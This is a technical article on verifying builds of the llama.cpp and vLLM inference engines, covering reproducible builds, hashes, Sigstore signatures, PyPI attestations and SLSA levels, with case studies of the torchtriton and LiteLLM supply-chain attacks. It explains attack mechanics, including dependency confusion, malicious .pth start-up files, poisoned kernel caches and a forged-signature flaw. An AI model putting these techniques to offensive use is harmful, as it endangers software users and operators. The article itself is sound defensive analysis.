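Differences in an engine build typically look like this:

| What diffoscope shows | Likely cause | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| A date or time | Clock of the build machine | Harmless; fix the time and rebuild |
| A name such as `/home/anna/llama.cpp` | Build directory | Harmless in messages; a library search path can decide which code loads |
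| Owners or permissions in an archive | Account that packed it | Owners are usually harmless; permissions can let others alter a file or run it as administrator |
| Build number or commit label | Settings or a shallow download | Harmless if the source is the same, which needs checking |
| Functions in a different order | Parallel jobs | Usually harmless; build with one job to test |
| Different instructions in most functions | Processor tuning or another compiler version | Doesn't suggest tampering, but makes the comparison useless |
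| One changed branch, or an extra function or library | Unknown | Unsafe until somebody explains it |

A harmless difference between two builds can change much of the resulting binary. If one build embeds a longer file path, everything after it may move, which changes addresses throughout the file. Many binaries also contain an identifier that the linker computes from their contents, so it changes whenever anything else does. A difference is explained only when removing its supposed cause makes it disappear, so the builder should fix one cause at a time and rebuild rather than risk judging the remaining differences by eye.

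### Comparing with the published binary

To check the official release, the builder has to copy the publisher's settings instead of choosing her own. llama.cpp's Linux release turns `GGML_NATIVE` off and compiles the processor code into several libraries, each for a different type of processor. The engine loads a suitable one when it starts. She has to compare all the libraries, because an attacker could change only the one for recent server processors, which her laptop would never load.

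She also needs the compiler version that Ubuntu offered on the day of the release. GCC normally records its version in the binaries it produces, and llama.cpp's programs print it with their build information, so she can usually find it. The pipeline then packs the files into a compressed archive, which records modification times and owners, so it makes sense to unpack the archive and compare the programs inside. Nobody appears to have published a byte-for-byte match with llama.cpp's official Linux binary.

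Debian's llama.cpp package is easier to reproduce because Debian records the exact version of every package present during a build. However, matching that package doesn't verify the llama.cpp project's own download. According to a message in Reproducible Builds' *Tools respecting SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH*, binaries from two distributions aren't guaranteed to match if the distributions ship different versions of GCC.

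### vLLM as the hard case

All these steps apply to vLLM, but it has many more inputs. Its October 2026 instructions describe two ways to install from a copy of the source, and only one compiles the engine.

The "Python-only build" is for developers who haven't changed any compiled code. The user downloads the source and installs it with `VLLM_USE_PRECOMPILED=1`. The installer then does the following:

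1. It finds the point where the user's copy branched off from the project's main line.
2. It downloads the wheel that the project built from that commit. If there isn't one yet, it searches up to 20 commits further back.
3. It stops if the compiled C++ and CUDA sources have changed in between. If only the Rust code or the setup script has changed, it prints a warning and continues.
4. It copies the compiled libraries and the Rust server program out of the wheel.

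The user ends up with a folder of readable source and an engine whose compiled parts all came from the publisher's build machine. If step 3 gave a warning, the Rust program may come from older source than the files next to it. The Docker build has the same option, so a container that someone "built from source" may contain no independently compiled code. The instructions openly describe the option as a way to save time, so it isn't deceptive. However, a log of a successful source installation is not evidence that anyone compiled the engine.

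vLLM's full build runs the compilers, including GCC 13 or newer, but it can still include code that others compiled. The instructions give settings for the vLLM project's shared online cache, which can supply precompiled parts of the build. The suggested command also selects a PyTorch binary based on the machine's NVIDIA driver, so it can install different builds of PyTorch on different machines.

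GPU code makes the build large because each generation of GPU needs its own machine code. vLLM's Docker build covers all supported GPU types by default. A user can request only her own GPU's type, but standard Docker builds have no access to the GPU, so PyTorch falls back to a common list of types. A builder who wants repeatable results should list the types explicitly. If she leaves any out, her files can't match the published wheel.

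In vLLM's example, an NVIDIA GH200 server compiles an image for two GPU generations in about 25 minutes, using 66 parallel jobs and about 15 GB of memory. If all 66 jobs were busy throughout, a machine that can run only six at a time would need about four and a half hours. Builds without GPU code can also need a large machine. Arm's *Build and validate vLLM for inference*, a tutorial for CPU-only servers, specifies at least 32 virtual processors, 64 GB of memory and 64 GB of disk space.

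A stricter build of vLLM is possible:

- The builder compiles PyTorch first, and then runs a script from the vLLM project that makes the engine use the existing PyTorch.
- She downloads CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open library of matrix routines, at a fixed commit and sets `VLLM_CUTLASS_SRC_DIR` to its location, so that the build doesn't fetch it from GitHub.
- She installs the remaining Python packages from a list of exact versions and hashes.
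- She turns off pip's isolated build environment. By default, pip works in a new folder with a random name each time, and the compiler can write that name into its output.

NVIDIA's code still comes precompiled when an inference engine is built from source. *building vllm from source* describes compiling vLLM for a single type of GPU. The build installs NVIDIA's matrix library, which does much of vLLM's arithmetic, and other CUDA components as ordinary Python packages.

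### Four depths of independence

"We compiled it ourselves" can describe very different amounts of work. It helps to state how deep the rebuild went:

| Depth | What the builder compiles | What still comes from others as binaries |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Engine | llama.cpp, or vLLM's extensions and Rust server | PyTorch and other libraries, compilers, CUDA |
| 2. Open dependencies | Also PyTorch, Triton, FlashInfer and similar libraries | Compilers, CUDA |
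| 3. Toolchain | Also GCC, LLVM, Rust, Python and the build tools | A small starting binary, CUDA and its compiler |
| 4. Closed vendor libraries | Nothing more, because the source is not public | cuBLAS, CUDA's compiler and assembler, parts of the driver, firmware |

For llama.cpp on a CPU, depth 1 covers most of the engine, and depth 3 is realistic. For vLLM on an NVIDIA GPU, depth 1 leaves out most of the code that does the model's arithmetic.

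Red Hat's pipeline for vLLM is an example of depth 2. It uses Fromager, an open-source tool that rebuilds a Python package and all its dependencies. The company says every build is deterministic, but its article doesn't compare two builds. The article's example version list fixes PyTorch at 2.10.0 and Triton at 3.6.0 but allows any vLLM version from 0.17.0 up to, but not including, 0.19.0. To repeat the build, an outsider would need the exact vLLM version and the hashes.

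Depth 3 is incomplete on NVIDIA hardware. LLVM, an open compiler framework, can translate CUDA code into PTX, an intermediate language for NVIDIA GPUs, but translating PTX into machine code still requires NVIDIA's closed assembler, `ptxas`, or the compiler inside the driver.

At depth 4 the builder can only check that the files are the vendor's own, or avoid them by running llama.cpp on a CPU. llama.cpp also supports AMD GPUs, whose compilers and libraries are largely open source, although their firmware is not. I think how much of an engine an outsider can rebuild depends more on the hardware than on any compiler setting.

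### Kernels that the user's machine compiles

The four depths leave out code that the engine compiles after installation, as vLLM can do with FlashInfer's kernels.

In the simplest case, the driver finishes the compilation. An engine can contain a GPU kernel as PTX, which the driver translates when the program loads. llama.cpp does this too. According to its guide, a build for all NVIDIA GPUs may need some compilation at run time.

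Triton is a language for writing GPU kernels in Python, and the installed package contains these kernels as source text. When the engine first needs a kernel, Triton translates it through LLVM into PTX, and `ptxas` turns the PTX into machine code for the computer's GPU. Under vLLM's instructions for NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs, users compile Triton itself from a chosen revision, but the build still takes `ptxas` from NVIDIA's CUDA image.

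With `torch.compile`, a PyTorch feature that vLLM uses by default, even the kernels' source code doesn't exist beforehand. PyTorch records a model's operations, merges some of them, and writes new kernels for that model and those settings. On a GPU, it usually passes these kernels to Triton. The generated code depends on the model, the GPU, the software versions and the options. It can also depend on timing, because the compiler may try several versions of a kernel and keep the fastest. Two machines can therefore end up with different code even if neither has been tampered with.

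No package hash covers these kernels. A hash of the PyTorch wheel covers only the program that writes them, just as a hash of GCC covers the compiler but not the programs it compiles. Even if the user carefully compiled every package elsewhere, she has to trust PyTorch's code generator, Triton, LLVM and `ptxas` on the machine where the engine runs.

She also has to trust the cache. These tools save compiled kernels in a cache folder, as FlashInfer does, and look up each one by a key they compute from inputs such as its source and the compiler settings. The key doesn't depend on the machine code, so an attacker who can write to the folder can replace a kernel's machine code and keep its key. The engine may then load the altered kernel at the next start without compiling anything.

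An operator can reduce this risk by starting with an empty cache that only the engine's own account can write to. She can also compile the kernels once in the controlled build environment, record their hashes and install them in a read-only folder, but she has to repeat this for each new model or GPU type. Downloading precompiled FlashInfer kernels avoids compiling them on the machine, but the operator then has to trust FlashInfer's build machine. Turning off `torch.compile` removes the kernels it generates but slows the engine, and the handwritten Triton kernels would still compile at run time.

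### What Linux distributions build

Most people won't do any of this themselves, but a distribution can do part of it for them. Debian has done the most visible work on llama.cpp. According to Debian's changelog, its llama.cpp package has used a separate shared copy of ggml, the library that does llama.cpp's arithmetic, since January 2026. Rebuilding only the llama.cpp package therefore doesn't rebuild that library. Debian's ggml build recipe turns off processor tuning, compiles all processor variants on the common architectures, and supports AMD GPUs and Vulkan, an open interface for many kinds of GPU. It contains no CUDA code, which a separate package compiles using NVIDIA's closed tools. Debian publishes that package's build recipe too.

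Debian leaves out the web interface because some of the JavaScript packages needed to rebuild it are not in Debian. The default is an older, simpler page. In a May 2026 notice to users, Kastner (2026) recommended downloading the project's own interface. That is sensible advice for anyone who wants its features, but users who follow it install a component that Debian did not compile.

Testing also has gaps. Debian runs no tests while building llama.cpp because many of them need a model, though it has run some basic ones on the finished package since January. The CUDA package skipped its tests because they need a GPU, according to a Debian build recipe. Such testing could miss a fault like the one in Red Hat's xFormers build, which lacked its GPU kernels.

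Debian compiles a CPU-only version of PyTorch for its main archive and has kept the CUDA version in a separate section for free software that depends on non-free components. Guix accepts only free software, so its official collection includes llama.cpp and a CPU-only PyTorch but no CUDA. Guix users can compare the hashes of their own builds with those of the binaries that Guix's servers offer.

Nix is less strict about licences. Its package collection can build PyTorch from source, but it also offers a package that unpacks the official PyTorch wheel. Its CUDA packages contain NVIDIA's binaries, which Nix checks by hash. The public server that supplies prebuilt Nix packages doesn't normally carry the CUDA builds, so users compile those themselves or rely on another server. llama.cpp's repository includes Nix build files with a list of pinned inputs, which describe a build environment more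 exactly than the official release workflow does.

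## What hashes, signatures and provenance attestations establish

Users who compile vLLM themselves still download NVIDIA's libraries already compiled, and most users download the whole engine that way. They can check a file's authenticity with a hash, a signature or a provenance attestation, which is a signed statement about where the file came from. Each check compares the file with a record that a person or machine made earlier, so it proves nothing beyond the information available to that person or machine.

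### Pinned hashes

A user can keep the record herself. In a requirements file, the list of packages that pip installs, an entry can include a hash:

```
vllm==VERSION --hash=sha256:HASH
```

With the option `--require-hashes`, pip stops if a file's hash isn't on a list the user supplies. The list must include an exact version and a hash for every dependency. The list for vLLM is long, so people generate it with a tool. A lock file is such a list in a fixed format. Pip 26.1 added experimental support for pylock.toml, a common lock file format, according to InfoQ's *Pip 26.1 Ships Dependency Cooldowns and Experimental Lockfile Support* (2026).

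Without such a list, pip compares each download only with the hash in PyPI's own index, and an attacker who controls the registry can change both. *Package managers have an integrity problem* (Ryan, 2026) tested 25 package managers against a simulated registry that added malicious code to genuine packages. Only Go's package manager and the C++ tool vcpkg verified everything they downloaded. Nine more, including uv, a popular alternative to pip, did so if the project had a lock file. Pip needed a lock file and extra steps.

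When pip compiles a package from a source distribution, it downloads and runs the package's build tools, which the hash list doesn't cover. The option `--only-binary :all:` avoids this by restricting pip to wheels.

Pinning only the version number is weaker than pinning a hash, because a release can contain many files and an attacker with access to a project's account could add a new wheel to an old, trusted release. Since July 2026, PyPI has rejected new files for releases older than 14 days. No confirmed attack on PyPI had used this method, according to SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026).

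A pinned hash shows that a file hasn't changed since somebody recorded the hash, but not that the file was right in the first place, as Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days*. In March 2026 an attacker uploaded malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to many AI models. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations* notes that their hashes were valid. Anyone who generated a lock file from those versions would have pinned the malware.

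Each upgrade downloads a new file, and the user has no earlier hash to check it against. As with a commit identifier, she can reduce the risk by comparing the file's hash with one that somebody else obtained. She can also delay upgrading by having pip 26.1 ignore packages younger than a chosen age. This doesn't verify the packages, but it gives other people time to find any problems.

### Signatures from a distribution or a registry

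One public key can verify the signatures on every release, so the user doesn't have to collect a new hash each time. What a signature proves depends on what the signer did before signing. Debian compiles packages on its own machines from source that vetted packagers upload, and then signs the result. Debian therefore built any package that its installer accepts (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*).

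Registries for programming languages accept finished files from anyone with an account. If such a registry signs a file, the signature shows that the file matches the upload. This protects users against a tampered mirror, but the registry would also sign a release uploaded with a stolen password.

Authors can sign their own files. PyPI used to accept signatures made with PGP, an older signing system, but authors had to keep a secret key safe for years and users had to find out which key was the author's. PyPI has since replaced PGP signatures with a system that ties each signature to a named account or build workflow.

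### Keyless signing with Sigstore

That system relies on Sigstore, a set of free public signing services. Sigstore's "keyless" signing does use a key, but the key exists for only a few minutes. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* and Sigstore's *Security model* describe the process. The times below come from a real signature on a wheel of sampleproject, a demonstration package whose attestation PyPI examines in detail in its technical documentation.

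1. The release pipeline runs on a service such as GitHub Actions. It asks GitHub for an identity token, a short-lived signed message that identifies the repository and the workflow (the script that runs the build or release).
2. The pipeline creates a key pair in memory. It sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that binds the public key to the workflow's identity. Sampleproject's certificate was valid from 22:37:07 to 22:47:07 on 6 November 2024. Fulcio also enters every certificate in a public log.
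4. The pipeline signs a statement containing the file's hash and throws the secret key away.
5. It sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, a second public log, which adds them with a signed time. For sampleproject this was 22:37:08.
6. Months later, a verifier checks that the certificate comes from Sigstore and identifies the expected workflow, that the signature and the hash fit the file, and that the logged time falls within the ten minutes.

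The last comparison lets a verifier accept a signature made with a short-lived key. The certificate expired long ago, but the log records that the signature existed while the certificate was valid.

Rekor stores its entries in a Merkle tree. It hashes the entries, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, depends on every entry. Rekor signs the root. A verifier can confirm that sampleproject's entry is in the tree, which has 25,232,885 entries, by recomputing the root from only that entry and twelve hashes. Rekor can't alter an old entry without detection, because the root would change and anyone who had kept the earlier root could prove the change.

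The verifier still has to trust GitHub to issue tokens honestly and Fulcio to check them. If someone steals a workflow's token, they can use it to get a valid certificate from Fulcio. The logs make this visible afterwards but don't prevent it, and Sigstore warns that misbehaviour may go unnoticed if nobody monitors the logs.

Users can easily skip comparing the signer's identity with the one they expect. Anyone with a GitHub account can get a valid Sigstore signature on any file, so a valid signature alone proves almost nothing. Users have to know beforehand that vLLM's releases should come from the repository `vllm-project/vllm` and not from one with a similar name.

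### What a PyPI attestation contains

PyPI's Trusted Publishing uses the same identity tokens for uploads. A project registers its repository and workflow with PyPI. When the workflow publishes a release, it exchanges its token for a short-lived upload credential, so the project no longer has to store a password-like key that someone could steal.

PEP 740, a Python standard, adds Sigstore attestations to these uploads. Projects that publish from GitHub usually get them without extra work, because PyPI's official publishing workflow has generated them by default since version 1.11.0 (Trail of Bits, *Attestations*, 2024). PyPI accepts two types of attestation per file: a publish attestation, which records the workflow that uploaded the file, and SLSA provenance, which describes the build.

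Sampleproject's publish attestation contains the following:

| Information | Value for sampleproject | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| File name | `sampleproject-4.0.0-py3-none-any.whl` | The workflow |
| SHA-256 hash of the file | `c23e447e…` | The workflow |
| Type of attestation | PyPI publish, version 1 | The workflow |
| Further details | Empty | The workflow |
| Repository and workflow | `pypa/sampleproject`, `release.yml` | Fulcio |
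| Source commit | `621e4974…` | Fulcio |
| Kind of build machine | Hosted by GitHub | Fulcio |

The workflow's signature also covers a short prefix with the message's type and length, so nobody can pass the statement off as another kind of message.

The source commit is therefore in the certificate, not in the statement that the workflow signs. Fulcio copies it from GitHub's token into a field that Sigstore calls the Source Repository Digest. This field identifies the commit on which the workflow was running when it signed the file. The file was usually built from that commit, but the attestation doesn't prove it, because a workflow can upload a wheel that another machine built from something else.

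SLSA provenance links a file to a commit, a build service and build instructions. However, PyPI accepts provenance from any workflow in the project's repository, not only the registered release workflow, so a careful user also has to check which workflow signed it.

In November, PyPI introduced a security tab that shows "full provenance" if every file in a release has an attestation of either type (PyPI, 2026). A release can therefore get this label with publish attestations alone, without any signed account of how it was built. The tab's warnings may be more useful. For example, one appears when a project stops publishing attestations, which can happen when an attacker uploads a file with a stolen key.

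PyPI verifies attestations at upload, but `pip install` does not check them by default, so a compromised registry could serve an altered file with an attestation that no longer matches it. In Ryan's tests, only Go's package manager verified signatures by default, and he classed both pip's and uv's verification as missing or incomplete. The reasons for this are partly technical. In the forum thread *Ideas for client side package provenance checks*, one of the people behind PEP 740 wrote that he wanted uv to verify attestations but lacked a stable Sigstore implementation in Rust, the language uv is written in.

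Lock files may eventually help catch packages uploaded by an unexpected publisher. The pylock.toml format has a field for each package's publisher, such as a GitHub repository and workflow, as the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *How to publish Python packages with digital attestations* shows. This field protects users only if the installer compares it with the attestation on each new release.

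### The SLSA build levels

Provenance is only as good as the machine that writes it. SLSA grades this in levels:

| Build level | What the publisher provides | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the build ran, possibly unsigned | Anyone who can replace the file can write a false record |
| 2 | A hosted build service that creates and signs the record | Malicious code in one build may reach the signing key or influence other builds |
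| 3 | A service that also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the project's build commands | The source, a dependency or the service itself may be malicious |

Level 3 also requires that one build cannot add false entries to a cache that another build uses. llama.cpp's pipeline caches compiled output between runs, so its maintainers would have to rule this out before claiming Level 3.

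No level requires anyone to repeat the build. A provenance attestation is the build service's own account of the build, which an independent rebuild can test. If an intruder took over the build service, as happened at SolarWinds, the service could sign a record that names the right commit for a file containing extra code.

The record may also be incomplete. SLSA doesn't require a full list of dependencies even at level 3, which matters for a build like vLLM's that downloads code from other repositories while it runs. Trail of Bits' *Securing the software supply chain with the SLSA framework* (2024) argued that provenance on PyPI would leave attackers only two routes, compromising the source code or forging a GitHub token. That seems too optimistic, because third-party components in the workflow run with the workflow's identity, and Nesbitt notes that a compromised workflow can publish a malicious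 release.

### Signed container images

Many operators install an engine as a container image, which contains vLLM, PyTorch, CUDA libraries and system files. An image has a tag, such as `latest`, and a digest, which is the SHA-256 hash of a small file called the manifest. The manifest lists the hashes of the image's layers, so the digest covers every byte. Unlike a tag, a digest always identifies the same image. Starting a server from a digest gives the same protection as pinning a hash, with the same weakness on the first download.

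Sigstore's tool for images, cosign, signs the digest using the steps above. To verify an image, the operator supplies the identity that she expects:

```
cosign verify \
  --certificate-identity "$WORKFLOW" \
  --certificate-oidc-issuer "$ISSUER" \
  "$IMAGE@sha256:$DIGEST"
```

`ISSUER` is the service that confirms the workflow's identity, such as GitHub's token service. Docker compares the layers with the manifest when it downloads an image, but it doesn't run this signature check automatically. To enforce signing on a cluster of servers, an administrator has to install a policy that rejects unsigned images.

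A valid signature shows that the named workflow signed the whole package, but not that it compiled the contents. In vLLM's case, much of the content comes from PyTorch and NVIDIA. The signature also doesn't cover anything the container adds after it starts, such as kernels it compiles or plugins it loads from a folder on the host.

### Checking a vLLM wheel

The following commands check a vLLM release from PyPI. The user sets `VERSION` to the release number and `REPO` to the full address of the `vllm-project/vllm` repository on GitHub, and runs the commands in an empty folder.

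```
python -m pip install pypi-attestations
python -m pip download --no-deps --only-binary :all: "vllm==$VERSION"
WHEEL=$(ls vllm-*.whl)
sha256sum "$WHEEL"
pypi-attestations verify pypi --repository "$REPO" "pypi:$WHEEL"
```

The final command follows the pattern that ONNX, a project that maintains a common file format for AI models, gives its users. It downloads its own copy of the wheel, so the user still has to connect the result to the copy on her disk. PyPI offers each file's attestations for download. If she saves them as `provenance.json`, this command prints the first signed statement:

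```
jq -r '.attestation_bundles[0].attestations[0].envelope.statement' \
  provenance.json | base64 -d
```

The hash in the statement should match the output of `sha256sum`. She can then install exactly that file with `python -m pip install --no-deps "./$WHEEL"`.

Not every project publishes attestations. If this release has none, verification fails and the security tab shows "no provenance". PyPI stresses that this isn't a sign of tampering, but the user then has to rely on the registry alone for the hash. PyPI's scheme doesn't cover the wheels on vLLM's own package index.

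If both checks succeed, the user may believe that:

- her wheel is identical to the one in the signed statement;
- a workflow with the identity of vLLM's GitHub repository signed that statement during the certificate's ten minutes;
- the signature is in a public log, where the vLLM developers could notice one that they didn't make.

ONNX tells its users that a successful verification also confirms that the project's own pipeline built the file. A publish attestation alone does not establish this, because it shows who published the file, not who compiled it. If SLSA provenance is present, the user can also see the commit from which the build service claims to have built the wheel. The provenance does not establish that this claim is true or that the commit is harmless.

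The result also covers only one package, because `--no-deps` leaves out PyTorch and the other dependencies, each of which needs its own check. The verification tool was itself downloaded from PyPI just beforehand. A malicious copy could report success for anything, so a cautious organisation would keep one tested copy and run it on a separate machine.

### NVIDIA's closed libraries

For CUDA and cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network routines, the available check depends on how the files arrive:

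| Source | What the user can compare |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA's repositories for Linux package managers | A signature from NVIDIA's repository key, which the package manager checks automatically |
| Standalone CUDA installer | A published MD5 checksum |
| Separate archives for each library | SHA-256 hashes in a list that NVIDIA publishes with each version |
| Python packages such as the one for cuBLAS | PyPI's SHA-256 hash, and an attestation if there is one |

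The repository signature is the most convenient, though users have to trust the first download of NVIDIA's key. NVIDIA replaced the key in 2022, and administrators had to install the new one on existing machines.

Researchers can easily create two files with the same value under MD5, an old hash function. But an attacker who wants to replace NVIDIA's installer has to match the value of a file that already exists, and no practical method for that is known. The checksum would not protect against an attacker who could also influence NVIDIA's original file. A checksum on the same website as the installer also doesn't help if an attacker controls the website.

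PyTorch's GPU packages usually bring in the Python versions of these libraries, so a server can hold two copies of cuBLAS, one from NVIDIA's repository and one from PyPI. Verifying the copy from NVIDIA's repository doesn't help if the engine loads the one from PyPI. On Linux, `/proc/PID/maps` lists the libraries that a running engine has loaded, where `PID` is the engine's process number.

None of the checks in the table can detect tampering that happens before NVIDIA signs the software. If someone tampered with NVIDIA's build machines, the company would sign the result with its real key, and every check would pass.

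### If a signature algorithm fails

A signature is secure only as long as nobody can work out the secret key from the public one or forge a signature some other way. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. Because the flaws are mathematical, correcting a program won't remove them. The companies said the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public.

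They named no algorithms, and it is not known whether package signing is affected. PEP 740 attestations use ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature method, with the P-256 curve. The certificate and log entry for sampleproject also carry ECDSA signatures. Bloomingbit (December 2026), in *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048*, relayed a Financial Times report that the research did not break RSA-2048, a widely used alternative to ECDSA, but this is not evidence about ECDSA itself.

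An attacker who could recover ECDSA keys would gain little from sampleproject's ten-minute key, because a new signature would lack a log entry from the ten minutes when the key was valid. The long-lived keys of Fulcio and Rekor would be much more useful, because the attacker could use them to issue certificates in vLLM's name and forge matching log entries. Old entries would keep some value if independent parties had saved earlier roots of the log.

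Pinned hashes are probably safer than signatures. The two companies stated that their findings don't affect the post-quantum standards, which NIST, the US standards institute, chose to withstand quantum computers. One of these, the signature scheme SLH-DSA, can be built entirely on SHA-256. A method for finding a second file with a given SHA-256 hash would very likely weaken that scheme, so the companies probably haven't found one. This is an inference from a short statement, but it's a good reason to record the hashes of trusted engine files now, while their signatures still provide some evidence of authenticity.

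A flaw in Sigstore, which has nothing to do with that announcement, shows that signatures can also fail when the mathematics is sound. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, a disclosure from the security company that found it, describes how one stolen identity token allowed an attacker to forge signatures indefinitely. It concerned Ed25519, another elliptic-curve method. A signature there consists of a point *R* and a number *S*, and a verifier accepts it if

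*S·B* = *R* + *h·A*,

where *B* is a fixed point, *A* is the public key, and *h* is a hash that depends on the message. Sigstore accepted as a public key the curve's identity point, which acts like zero in addition. With that key, *h·A* is zero for every message, so a single signature fits every file.

The attacker would use the stolen token to get a certificate for this worthless key and have the signature timestamped within the ten minutes. Because the timestamp covered the signature and not the file, the same certificate, signature and timestamp would work for any file, even years later. Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November 2026, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day. A verifier that strictly follows PEP 740 should have rejected such a key, since the standard allows only ECDSA. Users of Sigstore's other tools need the updated versions.

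NIST published two post-quantum signature standards, SLH-DSA and ML-DSA, in 2024, but PyPI's attestations don't use them yet. ML-DSA signatures are at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for ECDSA on P-256, but the difference hardly matters for a wheel of several hundred megabytes. Agreeing on formats is harder than accommodating the larger signatures. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Index hosted attestations* defines only version 1, ties it to ECDSA, and requires verifiers to reject every other version. PyPI also rejects uploads with two attestations of the same type for one file, so a project can't currently attach both an old and a new signature during a transition.

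Newer signature schemes carry their own risks. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that was still a candidate for standardization and wasn't used in any production system. Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless support a faster move to the finished post-quantum standards, and both plan to complete their own migrations in the first half of 2027.

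## Attacks through stolen accounts and confused package names

Most of the attackers described here published malware under a project's real name, and one registered a name on PyPI that a project used but did not own there. None of them had to break a hash or forge a signature. Each time, pip worked as designed and installed a file that matched the registry's record.

Only torchtriton, the oldest case, imitated a component that inference engines run on. The others are libraries installed next to an engine or in front of one. They still matter here because code from any package in a Python environment can run inside the engine's processes.

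### torchtriton, December 2022

PyTorch publishes nightly builds, which are daily versions of its newest code, on its own package index. In December 2022, the Linux builds depended on torchtriton, a package containing the GPU kernel compiler Triton. PyTorch hosted torchtriton on its own index but had not registered the name on PyPI, and somebody else registered it there.

*PyTorch Dependency Confusion Attack*, by adamcysec, quotes the installation command for PyTorch's nightly builds, which used the option `--extra-index-url`. This option makes pip search PyTorch's index in addition to PyPI, so pip found two packages called torchtriton and installed the one a stranger had uploaded to PyPI. PyTorch explained in its incident notice that PyPI takes precedence. More exactly, pip pools the packages from both indexes and picks the highest version, so whoever owns a name on PyPI can get their package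 installed by giving it a higher version number. Users who ran the official command got a genuine PyTorch with a fake dependency. Security researchers call this dependency confusion.

The false package contained an extra program among Triton's files. It collected the machine's name, the user's name and the environment variables, which often include passwords and access tokens. It also read the keys for logging in to other machines and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. It sent this data out disguised as DNS queries, the lookups that computers use to find internet addresses. The program ran only when another program imported Triton, which PyTorch did not do by default, so some people who installed the package probably never ran the program. PyTorch did not estimate how many people ran it.

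The notice covers installations between 25 and 30 December. PyTorch learned of the package at about 16:40 GMT on the 30th, and did not say who had noticed it. It then took these steps:

- It removed every nightly build that depended on torchtriton.
- It renamed the dependency pytorch-triton and registered a placeholder on PyPI, so that nobody could repeat the attack.
- It asked PyPI to delete the malicious version and hand over the old name.

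The stable releases did not use torchtriton. According to Wiz (2022), a cloud security company, the uploader denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. Outsiders cannot confirm the deletion, and a harmless demonstration would not have needed people's private login keys.

The malware was never in the source code of PyTorch or Triton. An outsider could have rebuilt PyTorch perfectly and still installed the malware, because pip chose the wrong package. adamcysec asks whether pip is to blame, and pip's pooling rule is certainly risky. But a project with its own index, such as vLLM, can protect its users without waiting for pip to change if it registers every package name from that index on PyPI.

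### LiteLLM, March 2026

Some companies use LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to AI models, as a central gateway that stores their access keys for several model providers. An attacker who infects a single machine can therefore obtain many credentials.

The attack began with Trivy, an open-source program that scans software for security flaws. On 19 March, attackers who had obtained credentials for the Trivy project published a malicious version. They also moved 76 of the 77 version tags of its GitHub component to malicious commits, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026).

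LiteLLM's release pipeline used Trivy to check LiteLLM itself. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, the company's chief executive and technology chief, named three mistakes:

- The pipeline did not fix Trivy's version.
- All its steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read secrets meant for other steps.
- Those secrets included long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI.

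OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), a Python advisory database entry coordinated by PyPI's security engineer, describes the same route. Both the maintainers and the registry therefore support this account, which is more confirmation than most such incidents have. Other accounts differ in the details. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) places the theft on GitHub's build machines, but the maintainers wrote that everything ran on CircleCI, a competing service.

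On 24 March the attackers used the stolen token to upload two versions straight to PyPI, bypassing the project's release process. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC, and version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later, at 10:52. GitHub had no tag for either version, and the maintainers found no malicious code in the main branch. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that the attack did not affect people who had installed from the repository or who ran the official Docker image.

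### Start-up files

The malicious code in LiteLLM 1.82.7 was in the gateway component and ran only if a program loaded that component. Version 1.82.8 was much more dangerous because it also contained a file called `litellm_init.pth`.

Python keeps installed packages in a folder called site-packages. Each time Python starts, it reads every file there whose name ends in `.pth`. These files let a package add folders to the list where Python looks for code, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with `import`. The malware in version 1.82.8 therefore ran whenever any Python program started in the same environment, even one that did not use LiteLLM. Snyk noted that Python's developers had acknowledged the risk but had not changed the behaviour.

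The malware would start with the next Python process after installation, because pip has already read the start-up files by the time it unpacks a new one. According to several accounts, it ran during installation, but the difference has little practical effect on most machines.

Attackers can also use start-up files to get around the package checks on an inference engine. A malicious package installed alongside vLLM can include a start-up file that runs before any of vLLM's own code. Restricting plugins with `VLLM_PLUGINS` doesn't prevent this, because vLLM reads that variable later. Such code could copy prompts or change the sampler, though the LiteLLM malware is not known to have done either. That malware searched for login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, encrypted what it found, and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. It also tried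 to install a backdoor that checked for new instructions every five minutes, so uninstalling LiteLLM was not enough to clean a machine.

### The bug that exposed the malware

The start-up file launched a second Python process to do the stealing. That process read the same start-up file and launched a third, and so on until the machine ran out of memory.

Callum McMahon, an engineer at the research company FutureSearch, was among the first victims. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reproduces his log. At 10:58 UTC, six minutes after the upload, a plugin in his code editor fetched version 1.82.8 as a dependency. About 11,000 Python processes severely slowed his laptop, and he forced it to restart at 11:09. He then investigated with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It first classified the suspicious commands as "not malware", probably left over from one of its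 own sessions. At 11:40 it found the start-up file. McMahon downloaded a fresh copy of the package into an isolated container, confirmed that the file was there too, and emailed PyPI at 11:58.

The restart interrupted the backdoor's installation and left an empty file. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reported minimal damage and no leak of user data. McMahon's login keys and cloud credentials may still have reached the attackers before the crash. Later that day he reopened his editor and accidentally started the malicious package again.

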